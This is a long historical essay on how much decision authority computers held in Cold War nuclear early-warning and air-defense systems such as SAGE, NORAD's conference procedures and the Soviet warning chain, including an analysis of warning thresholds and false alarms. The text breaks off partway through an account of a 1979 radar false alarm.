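# Machine Decision Authority in Cold War Command and Early Warning Systems

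## The steps from detection to launch, and who can take them

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built a network of sensors, computers, command posts and radio links to detect a nuclear attack and direct nuclear forces in response. Such a network is usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American network started in the 1950s with a line of northern radars that watched for Soviet bombers, and it grew once missiles could also reach the United States. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and infrared satellites later raised that to 25 or 30, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union was some years behind. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) dates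 its first working warning radars to 1970 and the start of full satellite operations to 1982.

Half an hour is too short for people to collect readings from Greenland, Alaska and England, compare them and plot the tracks by hand, so computers did a large share of the work. The historical question is how much of that work amounted to deciding. The American senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated a run of false alarms, thought that none of it did. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they wrote that the country depended on computers for its warning but that computers did not control it. That may well be right of the system as a whole, but it is hard to check in that form because a machine can determine the outcome of one stage and have no part in the next.

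### Five steps, followed through one attack

The process can be divided into five steps. The first is detecting a physical sign, such as the heat of a rocket motor. The second is assessing whether the sign means an attack and, if so, how large it is. The third is deciding how to respond. The fourth is transmitting the order to the forces in a form they will accept, and the fifth is executing it.

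| Step | United States, about 1980 | Soviet Union, 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Satellites, then ground radars | Satellites, then ground radars |
| Assess | NORAD, in conference with SAC and the Pentagon | Warning computers, then a ladder of command posts up to the General Staff |
| Decide | The president | The political leadership, with the top military command |
| Transmit | Coded emergency action message | Kazbek, an automated command network |
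| Execute | Bomber, missile and submarine crews | Strategic Rocket Forces, submarines, bombers |

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, ran air defense and assessed missile warnings. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha, Nebraska, controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

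If the Soviet Union had launched land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) at the United States simultaneously in 1981, the ICBMs would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. The SLBMs would have taken 15 minutes or less, and perhaps even less to reach a target near the coast such as Washington. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes what the United States would do in such an attack.

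Satellites detect the missiles' burning motors shortly after launch. Coastal radars detect the SLBMs within minutes, and the northern radars detect the ICBMs several minutes later. The Pentagon wanted both satellite and radar evidence under a rule known as dual phenomenology, which required two sensors that work on different physical principles to detect the attack.

Meanwhile, duty officers at four command posts (NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command center and its underground alternate in Maryland) joined a conference call. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of call. A missile display conference compared the data. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference added the president, and none had ever been convened when the senators wrote. The NORAD commander's judgment determined whether the call moved up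 a level. Under a White House notification table of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a "medium" or "high" assessment from NORAD immediately turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference. The president joined when the senior participant asked.

Officially, only the president could release nuclear weapons. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to his former aide Robert Gates, whose memoirs the National Security Archive quotes. The order would then go out as an emergency action message. Hamre and colleagues explain that the forces stood ready to execute any message that met the exact specifications of code and format. A crew's job was to check that an order was genuine, not to judge whether it was wise.

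Executing a launch order also takes time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group, puts the American launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for SLBMs. During an incoming ICBM's flight, that leaves at most 28 minutes for all the earlier steps if the United States launches ICBMs, and 18 if it launches SLBMs. If a submarine missile were 15 minutes away, a president who wanted to launch the ICBMs before it hit would have 13 minutes for detection, confirmation, the conference, the briefing and the decision. American missile submarines at sea were safe from attack and could wait. The pressure to act quickly came from bombers on runways, ICBMs whose silos no longer looked safe, and command posts, which the first SLBMs might destroy.

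The Soviet chain had the same five steps but divided the work differently at the second step. Satellites sent their images to a control station called Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the designers first planned two channels, an automatic one and a visual one through which an operator would help evaluate events. They later dropped the operator's channel. The system set the threat level and passed it on by itself. The operator separately reported that a warning had gone out, and could argue that the posts above should block it.

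Those posts belonged to the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff, in ascending order. If the staff at every post believed the alarm, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which only readied the network to carry a launch order. In the Russian arrangement that Ryabikhin describes, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a Cheget briefcase, a portable terminal for sending launch permission through Kazbek. Permission takes effect when codes arrive from at least two of the briefcases. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which could send launch orders by rocket if the leadership had been destroyed.

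### What counts as deciding

Decision authority is the power to settle a step in the chain from detection to launch, so that the next step follows unless someone intervenes. It differs from computing, advising and carrying out orders, which can look the same from outside. A computer that works out where a missile will land is computing. If an officer reads the result and is free to discard it, the computer has advised. A crew that turns its keys on a valid order is carrying out someone else's decision. A person or machine has authority over a step if their output determines what happens next when everyone further along just does what the rules prescribe.

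By that test, NORAD's commander had real authority over one step. A "high" assessment from Cheyenne Mountain put the country's leaders on the telephone, but it could not fire anything. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep separate commands for judging whether an attack was under way and for responding to it. Nobody they asked disagreed, although they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

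The more familiar terms are in, on and out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, uses them to sort robotic weapons into three classes by the part a person plays, and the same classes fit any automated action. With a person in the loop, the action needs someone's approval. With a person on the loop, it goes ahead unless someone stops it. With people out of the loop, no one can approve or stop it.

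Cars provide examples of all three. The adaptive cruise control that Mitsubishi introduced in 1992 only warned of an obstacle and left the braking to the driver (in the loop). Current versions slow the car themselves while the driver watches and can override them (on the loop). An airbag inflates before anyone in the car could approve or prevent it (out of the loop).

DiNapoli (2026), an American military lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department should give up these terms, partly because whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if it includes the whole drive, with the steering and the choice to switch the cruise control on, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance. Some writers also count the person who wrote the code. By that definition every machine has had a human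 in the loop, so the phrase can't distinguish one machine from another.

This is a good objection to labelling whole systems, but a much weaker one to labelling a single step. Someone could check the claim that no human had to approve the threat level before it went up the chain of command, whereas "the Soviet warning system had a human in the loop" is close to meaningless.

### How a veto can be empty

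DiNapoli's more fundamental complaint is that the loop vocabulary sets no minimum standard for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on, with no other information, is as much in the loop as a commander who has studied the evidence. Human Rights Watch had already conceded something similar by counting weapons with a supervisor on the loop as fully autonomous where the supervision was too limited to matter.

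*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a person's oversight to be effective. The overseer needs causal power, meaning an action that changes the outcome; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action; self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift; and fitting intentions. Options that lack causal power, such as a stop button that doesn't work, are called "pseudo-options". The paper was written with modern AI in mind, but the conditions readily apply to a warning center, and three ways of failing them come up repeatedly in the nuclear case.

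Lack of time is the most obvious limit on human control. DiNapoli cites C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies each target, but a former operator thought the time allowed was close to the limit of human reaction. Nuclear warning allowed minutes rather than moments, but Podvig argues that even this is so little time that the procedures for assessing and deciding have to be almost automatic, and that there might be no time to recognize a false alarm.

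An overseer may also have enough time but no other data to check the machine's output against. In 1980 the satellites and coastal radars fed all four American command posts directly, so an officer at SAC could compare the raw warning of an SLBM attack with NORAD's version of it. The northern radars that tracked ICBMs reported only to NORAD. The other three posts saw only NORAD's processed result from those radars, so their review added little protection against an error in it.

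An officer's authority also depends on the default response set by standing instructions. Until the false alarms of June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack. The officer formally gave the order, but the instructions left no room for judgment, so an indication on the screen in effect settled the matter. SAC afterwards required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the force. This gave the officer a good deal more authority over the decision, although the equipment and the officer's rank stayed the same.

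### What can be taken back

SAC could accept such a sensitive rule because it only sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines, which they shut down again when the warning proved false. Even a bomber that had taken off to escape destruction needed further orders from senior leaders before it could attack, and its flight lasted hours, so the crew could still turn round. Hart and Goldwater thought it quite proper for SAC's commander to have the power to order these precautions, since the whole force could have been destroyed on the ground while he waited for certainty.

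Unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. Launch on warning means firing missiles after an attack is detected but before the first warhead lands. It requires a much more reliable assessment than a bomber alert does, because a false signal that would only send bombers up unnecessarily could instead start a nuclear war.

Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, relied on this difference in 1980 when he assured the president that human safeguards left no chance of "irretrievable actions". His assurance did not cover the Soviet reaction to an American alert, which might come before the engines were switched off. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet duty officers might read such an alert as a threat and raise their own alert level, and a Pentagon official would not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive.

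Four questions follow from all this, and they can be put to any system in which a machine had some part in the chain:

1. Which step did the machine settle?
2. Could a person stop it?
3. What did that person know that the machine did not?
4. Could the action be undone?

In the Soviet system, the machine made the first assessment of the threat level. The operator could not stop it and could only try to persuade the higher posts, which could. An alarm could be withdrawn until somebody acted on it. People disagreed about whether to remove the operator's channel. Ryabikhin reports that the chief designers argued for removing it because highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and others had tested and kept improving it, whereas an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. That argument is strong for situations the specialists had foreseen but much weaker for those they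 had not, because the algorithm was finished before the event and the operator was there to see it.

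## What SAGE computed and what its operators decided

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the American air defense system of the late 1950s, a network of radars and computers for finding Soviet bombers and directing fighters and missiles against them. It was semi-automatic because machines carried out some steps and people had to carry out others. The work passed back and forth between them several times from the first radar echo to the interception. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, describes SAGE as the first network of digital computers to do a critical job in real time, so its designers had no earlier example to copy when they divided the work.

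### Why the Air Force wanted a computer

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Truman administration approved a network of 75 radar stations. People did most of the work by eye and voice. An operator watched a radar screen and read an aircraft's position to someone at another station, who plotted it. This "voice-telling" caused more errors and delays than anything else in air defense, and faster bombers would leave less time for it.

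*The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official Air Force history, reports that some critics expected the new network to stop only 5 to 30 percent of an attacking force. The upper end of that range was excellent by the standards of the Second World War. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 percent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. But those bombers carried conventional explosives. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) cites a 1946 essay in which the engineer Louis Ridenour argued that a defense could destroy 90 percent of a force carrying atomic bombs and still lose whole cities to the rest.

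George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led an Air Force committee that proposed sending radar data to a digital computer. MIT had one, called Whirlwind, which was about to lose most of its Navy funding. In 1951 the university set up Lincoln Laboratory to develop the idea. The following summer a group of about 30 scientists estimated that existing and planned defenses would destroy at most 20 percent of attacking bombers, and that a much better system, with automatic communications and a line of radars across Canada, might destroy 60 to 70 percent.

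These forecasts were for equipment that mostly did not exist, and many generals doubted the gain was worth the price. Vandenberg thought a defense able to stop 25 percent was already very good and the money would be better spent on the American bomber force. The argument lasted until August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon. In October the National Security Council approved a set of air defense improvements that included automatic data handling and was estimated to cost $20 billion over five years.

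### The rival from Michigan

By then the Air Force had already chosen a computer system, against the wishes of its Air Defense Command, which guarded the continental United States and would have to use the system. The command had preferred a University of Michigan design called the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS).

ADIS adapted a British naval system. An operator at a radar screen marked each aircraft by hand to create a "track", an electronically stored record of one aircraft or formation and its movements. Experiments suggested that one operator could follow about ten tracks. The equipment would pass tracks to other centers automatically, eliminating voice-telling, and analog devices would help calculate interceptions. Lincoln's proposal, then called the Lincoln Transition System, assigned far more of the work to the computer.

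| | ADIS | Lincoln system |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters an aircraft | An operator at a radar screen | The computer, from radar data |
| Planned tracks per center | 100 of its own, 60 relayed from elsewhere | About 600 |
| Centers controlling the air battle | About 25 | Fewer than 10 |
| How to change a procedure | Largely by changing equipment | By rewriting the program |

Rozee argues that many officers distrusted a machine that would analyze a battle and issue orders, and that they saw little need for a pilot who took exact directions from a computer. The Michigan team had deliberately kept its system, ADIS, decentralized and close to existing practice so that officers would accept it. Rozee's argument is plausible, but some of the evidence comes from the memoirs of Valley, who was promoting Lincoln's rival system and thought little of the officers' grasp of computers. In October 1952, General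 Benjamin Chidlaw, head of the Air Defense Command, objected to Lincoln's system because of its timing. He told his superiors that it was too far off and should be redirected toward defense against ballistic missiles, while ADIS dealt with bombers from 1955.

Chidlaw's headquarters also had a practical reason to worry about control, because it was redrawing its chain of command and the number of headquarters it needed depended on how many tracks each center could handle. Volmar points out that the Lincoln plan merged two levels of command into one while assuring officers that their duties would hardly change. According to the plan, the system could be as centralized or decentralized as anyone liked, because the program could be rewritten.

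The choice between the two designs had little to do with how much a computer should decide. In January 1953 MIT's president, James Killian, threatened to withdraw the university from air defense work. Manufacturers showed little interest in ADIS, and Western Electric, the best-qualified firm, returned the specifications without comment. Air Force officers who visited both laboratories saw interceptions of real aircraft at Lincoln and simulated ones drawn by a pen plotter at Michigan. Valley recalled with some bitterness that Michigan's demonstration impressed most of them as much as Lincoln's. In May the general in charge of Air Force research told Chidlaw that the Air Force would support only Lincoln, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". An outside technical review by Bell Telephone Laboratories arrived seven months after the decision.

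### One aircraft through a direction center

The Air Force renamed Lincoln's system SAGE in 1954 and declared the first sector, which covered New York, operational on June 26, 1958. The sector's direction center, a windowless concrete blockhouse at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, housed two AN/FSQ-7 computers. These were vacuum-tube machines built by IBM, one working and one on standby.

Suppose an unexpected aircraft approaches New York from the Atlantic. The procedure described below comes from Lincoln's plan of January 1953, as Volmar summarizes it, but the equipment is what the Air Force later installed. SAGE never fully matched its plans, but the division of labor in them is clear.

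**Detection.** A coastal radar picks up the aircraft. A machine at the radar site, the AN/FST-2, turns the echo into digits and sends them to McGuire over a telephone line at 1,300 bits per second, so nobody has to read out a position. The crew at McGuire sees a picture the computer has drawn from these data, not the raw radar signal.

**Tracking.** The radar antenna turns once every 15 seconds, and each turn gives the computer a new position. The computer matches it to a track in its memory and updates that track's position. The surveillance crew watches the result, which stands unless they correct it by hand.

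**Identification.** The computer compares the track with filed flight plans and with the replies of friendly aircraft to an automatic radio challenge. In this case it can report that it found no match, but an identification officer has to classify the aircraft as friendly, hostile or unknown.

The SAGE computer recommended a fighter, a guided missile or an antiaircraft battery to attack an aircraft. An officer chose the target and approved the weapon assignment. Operators selected an aircraft's track by pointing a light gun, a pistol-shaped sensor, at its symbol on the screen.

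Once a fighter was in the air, the SAGE computer worked out a course to the target and kept revising it. It could send the course to the pilot or straight to the autopilot. The controller, who used to talk the pilot in by radio, watched and stepped in only if something looked wrong.

The Bomarc, an unmanned winged missile, depended even more heavily on this last step. Its intended targets were aircraft 150 to 250 miles from the launcher, far beyond the range of its own radar, so SAGE had to steer it from the ground until it was close enough for that radar to find the target.

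The term "semi-automatic" covered three levels of human control at McGuire. The crew was in the loop for identification and weapon assignment, on the loop for tracking and guidance, and out of the loop for the first conversion of an echo into data.

### What the tests measured

The early trials mostly tested whether the equipment could do the work. In 1950 and 1951 engineers connected a radar to Whirlwind by telephone line, but because of bad weather and faulty equipment they showed little more than that a computer could take in radar signals as data. By the end of 1953 Lincoln Laboratory was preparing to test a small working system on Cape Cod, with one long-range radar, two short-range ones and a limit of 64 tracks. The Air Force lent the laboratory six bombers and three interceptors for live experiments.

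McMullen, whose account runs to the end of 1958, gives no figure for the share of bombers SAGE intercepted in any exercise. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, wrote that tests under combat conditions "were fudged" to hide the system's flaws. Volmar finds factual errors in Edwards's account of SAGE but accepts his general criticism. The forecast of 60 to 70 percent is therefore poor evidence of how well the finished system would have performed.

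SAGE's capacity is better documented. Lincoln's 1953 plan estimated 600 simultaneous tracks. The later specification called for 400, and in late 1956 the Air Force learned that the machines in production would handle about 100, because their main memory was too small. The remedy was to enlarge the memory from roughly 8,000 registers to 65,000, but the first 14 computers would have to ship without the upgrade and receive it later. Some of the Air Force staff wanted to slow the program down until the machines met the specification. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the joint air defense forces, wanted SAGE running as soon as possible "with whatever capacity it may enjoy". He argued that even a degraded version would be far better than the manual system.

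A shortage of capacity mattered more in SAGE than it would have in a room full of plotters, because the computer worked through a fixed cycle of tasks and had to finish each before starting the next. The cycle was supposed to take less than 15 seconds, the time of one radar sweep. With too many aircraft it would take longer, and new radar data would arrive before the computer had processed the old. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour covers two and a half miles in 15 seconds, so a track that missed a few updates could end up too far from the next echo for the computer to match them. In extreme cases, Volmar explains, the operators' screens would fade before the computer could redraw them, and their commands would overflow the memory set aside for them and be lost.

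People in the manual system had coped with overload differently, by passing on less and leaving out whatever they judged unimportant. Volmar calls this "slack" and thinks both the Michigan and the MIT engineers underestimated it. The manual system was too slow for a mass raid, but the designers who automated it had to decide in advance what to leave out, or do without such decisions.

Jamming was a more basic weakness, because an attacking bomber could transmit radio noise to drown out its own echo. Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, head of the Army Antiaircraft Command, warned in December 1955 that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jammed radars and broken communications, and he considered both likely. Mickelsen had a rival Army system to protect, but later historians with no such interest agree with him. Edwards wrote that SAGE was easy to jam, and Rozee thinks enemy bombers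 could have done it trivially. The Air Force answered some of the Army's criticisms before the secretary of defense in 1956, but centralization made this one harder to answer. When each radar station directed its own fighters, it could keep fighting after losing its link to headquarters, whereas a SAGE center had very little to work with once it lost its radar lines.

### Were people still in command?

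Major General Kenneth Bergquist, the Air Force's director of operations, assured the secretary of defense and the service chiefs in May 1956 that operators "will be capable of overriding computer decisions". Under a similar rule in the 1953 plan, machines would do the routine comparing and calculating, and people would monitor and approve any machine decision that affected "the safety of men and aircraft".

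Operators chose among tracks and options that the machine had already made, which weakens this assurance. An officer could refuse to attack the unidentified aircraft off New York, or pick a different weapon, but had no independent way to judge whether the echo was an aircraft, whether it belonged to this track or the one beside it, or where it would be in a minute. In the manual system, the person who judged an echo had been looking at the radar screen.

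Human approval is also limited because it makes wrongful attacks less likely but does little about a threat that the computer fails to show as one. If a bomber and an airliner cross paths and the computer swaps their tracks, the bomber takes on the airliner's flight plan and appears on the screen as friendly. Nobody proposes an attack on it, so nobody is asked to approve one. The airliner appears as unknown, and a person might save it by refusing to approve an attack.

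The engineers knew that someone had to decide what the crew would see. Jay Forrester, who ran Lincoln's computer division, attacked ADIS on this point. Its designers boasted that everyone could call up any information at any time, and Forrester asked, "Now how does he know when to want this information?" Lincoln instead wrote the choice into the program. Volmar observes that Forrester felt less need to ask the same question about his own system.

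This moved much of the discretion from the operations room to the programmers. The 1953 plan predicted that 5 to 20 people could maintain the programs for the entire country. In practice each site needed a staff about that size, and the System Development Corporation, the contractor that took over the programming, employed several hundred more. Every center had its own version of the program to suit its geography and weapons. These people made decisions about air defense before any attack, without knowing what it would look like.

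Defenders of SAGE could reply that humans still controlled the most important decision, the release of weapons. Under the approval rule, no computer could send a fighter or a Bomarc against an aircraft on its own authority. A fighter pilot could also look at the target before firing, and a controller could call the pilot back. This is a strong reply to the claim that SAGE automated the decision to attack, but it is weaker for Bomarc, which had nobody on board to notice that the supposed bomber was an airliner. The last human judgment about a Bomarc came at launch and rested almost entirely on the computer's picture.

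An operator overrode the computer by sending a command to that same computer. In the overload that Volmar describes, the computer might never register the command. The override would then be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and it would fail in a mass raid, when the computer was most likely to be wrong. A telephone or radio call to the fighter base would still have worked, if the controller knew that the computer had lost the command.

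On balance, people in SAGE kept the authority to attack but lost much of the authority to assess. Whether this was a bad arrangement depends on how well they had assessed by hand, and the low expectations for the manual network suggest they had not done it very well.

### The Army's dispute over a veto

The clearest contemporary argument about machine authority came from the Army, because the Air Force planned to use SAGE to direct Army weapons. The Army's Nike missiles defended cities and bases at short range, and the SAGE computer would assign a target to each battery. Mickelsen objected that this would completely exclude the Army from control of its own weapons. He was happy to receive early warning and target information from the Air Force, but said "detailed control" would make the missiles less effective. The Army was developing its own computer, Missile Master, to distribute targets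 among its batteries.

Partridge replied that two separate systems would waste missiles and money. Bergquist added that Army officers stationed at a SAGE center would have the same freedom as at their own posts, and better information. The dispute was plainly partly about budgets. Volmar notes the irony that the Air Defense Command had made much the same argument as Mickelsen a few years earlier, when it wanted ADIS and faced having SAGE imposed on it.

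In June 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson chose a compromise in which SAGE would control all air defense weapons but send its commands to the Nike batteries through Missile Master. Under the detailed rules, SAGE normally sent its firing instructions automatically, and the Army commander could review them before the batteries carried them out. Missile Master took over if SAGE failed or entered either of two partly degraded states.

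The commander could choose whether to review SAGE's choice of target, and without a review that choice stood. The computer therefore held decision authority over target assignment, subject to a veto. This veto was more useful than the override inside a SAGE center. The Army commander had a separate computer, and the Army wanted it to have its own long-range radar so the commander could check SAGE's picture against other evidence. The Air Force opposed that radar as wasteful duplication. It had a case on cost, but the duplicate evidence would have made the commander's review more informative.

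Connecting Missile Master to SAGE was slow. Missile Master sent data at 750 bits per second and SAGE at 1,300, so the two needed a converter and a common message format to exchange data. Tests of the link had only just begun in late 1959.

### Overtaken by missiles

In early 1954 the Air Defense Command expected to have 46 direction centers by January 1961 for about $1.1 billion. The date slipped repeatedly. Lincoln fell almost a year behind in writing the master program, and by 1958 the planned completion date was July 1963. Telephone lines alone were expected to cost more than $200 million a year, which astonished the House Appropriations Committee. A bulk discount reduced the estimate to $148 million. When congressmen asked in 1957 whether SAGE was too slow for its purpose, an Air Force official replied that the National Security Council had told the Air Force to build it, so the service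 had to "build the best that we know how to".

The Air Force eventually built 22 direction centers, one of them in Canada. Volmar puts the total cost at an estimated $11 billion and the 1962 running cost at $2 billion a year. By then the Soviet Union had put its money into missiles instead of a large bomber fleet. SAGE could not stop missiles, which could easily destroy its centers because all but the Canadian one stood above ground. In 1958 the Air Defense Command proposed replacing the centers with transistorized computers buried hundreds of feet down. The Air Force suspended that program the following year, after digging had started only at North Bay, Ontario. When North Bay opened in 1963, with the old vacuum-tube computers, five other centers had already closed. The last six ran until 1983.

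SAGE showed that a large organization could run its air defense through computers every day for decades, which many engineers had doubted in 1950. Because Soviet bombers never attacked, its years of operation do not show how operators would have used their veto in a mass attack.

### What later command systems inherited

SAGE had far more influence on later systems than on the defense of North America. In the late 1950s the Air Force started work on nearly two dozen computerized "command and control systems", and Volmar traces most of them back to SAGE in one way or another. Volmar quotes the historian Thomas Hughes, whose list of successors includes a control system for the Strategic Air Command, NATO's air defense network and the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which linked American headquarters around the world. Computers for missile warning also followed.

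SAGE's design spread largely through the engineers, officers and managers who had worked on it. They gathered around Hanscom Field in Massachusetts, where the Air Force was adding about one major electronic system a month by 1958. That year MIT spun off the MITRE Corporation to connect the parts of SAGE, and MITRE later worked on other military systems and civilian air traffic control. The SAGE veterans brought with them a design in which distant sensors fed a central computer, the computer built a common picture, and officers at consoles acted on it.

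In 1959 and 1960 some of these veterans, working as the Winter Study Group, examined how the new command systems should fit together. They distinguished "technical integration", giving headquarters compatible computers and communications, from "functional integration", settling which commander is responsible for what. They considered the first necessary but the second critical. The quarrel over the Nike missiles had shown the danger of engineers connecting machines before commanders had agreed on their responsibilities.

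Their deeper worry, as Volmar reads them, was that a system's design would build in assumptions about how an organization behaves and hide them from its users. In a situation the designers had not foreseen, the equipment would already have narrowed commanders' choices. The Air Force disliked being told how to run its research and tried to hold back the group's ideas, but they spread as the group's members moved to other projects.

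## How warning systems decide what looks like an attack

American missile warning sensors picked up far more signals than a crew could examine, so their computers discarded most of them before anyone saw them. A warning system reports an event only when the evidence reaches a threshold, which engineers set in advance, so the threshold determines which events people get to judge. An officer at a console could reject a false alarm, but could do nothing about a real missile whose signal fell below the threshold, because it never appeared on the screen.

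### What each sensor measured

By 1980 the main American sensors covered different parts of a missile's flight.

| Sensor | What it measured | When it would report an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Heat of a burning rocket motor | Shortly after launch |
| PAVE PAWS and older coastal radars | Position and speed of objects coming from the sea | Within minutes of an SLBM launch |
| BMEWS | Position and speed of objects coming from the north | Several minutes after the coastal radars |
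| PARCS | Position and speed of objects coming from the north | In the last part of an ICBM's flight |

BMEWS, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, consisted of large radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. PAVE PAWS, a newer type of radar, steered its beam electronically. PARCS, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System, stood in North Dakota and could help show what an attack was aimed at. In the 1960s the United States also used over-the-horizon radar, which bounced radio signals between the ground and the upper atmosphere across the Soviet Union. A rising missile disturbed the signals, so the radar could detect a launch within five to seven minutes.

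These sensors provided only indirect evidence of an attack. The satellites detected heat, and computers compared it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet missiles. Hart and Goldwater note that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look much the same in infrared. Radars detected moving objects, and computers used their paths to calculate where they had come from and where they would land. Satellites, spent rocket stages and the moon also return radar echoes.

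In 1960, the BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and generated one of the earliest false warnings of a missile attack. People soon recognized the report as false. The National Security Archive takes the episode from a classified Pentagon-sponsored history, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues 1975). The radar had correctly detected a solid object, but the system then misclassified an echo from about 240,000 miles away, evidently because it had no category for such an echo except a missile.

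### Where to set the threshold

A warning system should almost never miss an attack and almost never report one that isn't happening. These requirements "work against each other", as Turner (1969) put it in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. Turner illustrated the conflict with a hypothetical automatic system that counts apparent missile launches over the past five minutes and issues a warning when the count reaches a threshold.

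Suppose an attack consists of 20 launches within five minutes, and the system detects each launch with a probability of 70 percent. With a threshold of 11, it will warn of the attack about 95 percent of the time. The threshold has to be that high because of false detections. If these arrive at random at a rate of *r* an hour, and the counting window is *T* hours long, the expected number of false warnings an hour is

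r × (rT)¹⁰ × e^(−rT) ÷ 10!

This is the rate of false detections multiplied by the chance that exactly ten others occurred in the preceding window. The tenth power makes the result extremely sensitive to *r*. At 20.6 false detections an hour, the system gives two false warnings a year. At 21.5 it gives three, and at 50 it gives about 3,000.

A higher threshold would reduce false warnings but allow a larger attack to go unreported. With a threshold of 11, an enemy could launch 10 missiles without triggering a warning. If better sensors detected 99 percent of launches, the designers might be tempted to raise the threshold to 19, which would allow an enemy to launch 18 without triggering one. Turner preferred the lowest threshold that kept false warnings tolerable.

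These figures assume that false detections are independent. In practice, a single flash of heat might show up in several sensors, and a computer that failed to match the signals would count it several times. Turner kept the total at 20.6 false detections an hour but let them all arrive in pairs, and the number of false warnings rose from two a year to 149. When they arrived in threes, it rose above 1,000. Poor matching could also make harmless launches look like an attack. If the computer counted just over half of detected launches four times each, five peaceful launches would have a 69 percent chance of setting off a warning. Adding sensors improves detection but can therefore make false alarms worse.

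The acceptable number of false warnings depends on how people respond to them. Turner thought two a year were acceptable if they only put forces on alert, but that a message that could trigger a missile launch had to meet a far stricter standard. He described the choice as partly subjective. Engineers also had little data to calibrate the system because nobody could test it on a real attack. They had to infer its performance from their own trials and other countries' missile tests.

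### The three conference calls

The United States used a series of thresholds, each triggering a stronger response than the last. Crossing the lowest one started a telephone call. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, in the mid-1980s sensors automatically sent launch data to Cheyenne Mountain, and the NORAD command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command center opened a missile display conference. By then, the sensors and their computers had triggered a human review of the event, but its meaning was still undetermined.

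The missile display conference ended once NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed, which could direct the first steps to protect the forces, such as preparing an airborne command post for takeoff. The only higher level was the missile attack conference, which included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often the system reached each level in 18 months.

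| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The duty officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The senators do not explain the increase. The sensors had not necessarily become less reliable, since officers also called a routine conference when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. All 3,703 routine conferences followed either a change of that kind or a physical event that a sensor had detected.

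Conferences about a possible threat took place roughly twice a week. Only four events in the 18 months reached the threat assessment level, and two of those, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from computer faults at NORAD rather than sensor detections.

Tests could also trigger a missile display conference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases from that March. On March 5, engineers were running simulations at the western PAVE PAWS site, which was not yet in service, and its computer classified one simulated target as real. On March 6, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position during a satellite test, and the station transmitted test data as real data. NORAD convened a conference within minutes each time, and no forces reacted. Nothing in the March 6 data stream indicated a test, but the staff recognized the error at once because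 the organizers had notified everyone involved 72 hours ahead and had a voice line open.

### Three alarms from the radars

More serious alarms reached William Odom, an army colonel and military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. On June 21, 1978, a computer error in PARCS led the Pentagon to hold a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third that year. Odom explained in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. Satellites and BMEWS should have detected any ICBMs long before PARCS could.

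That kind of reasoning helped less with a submarine-launched missile, which left little time for other sensors to report. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on another threat assessment conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The missile was predicted to land in the ocean 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

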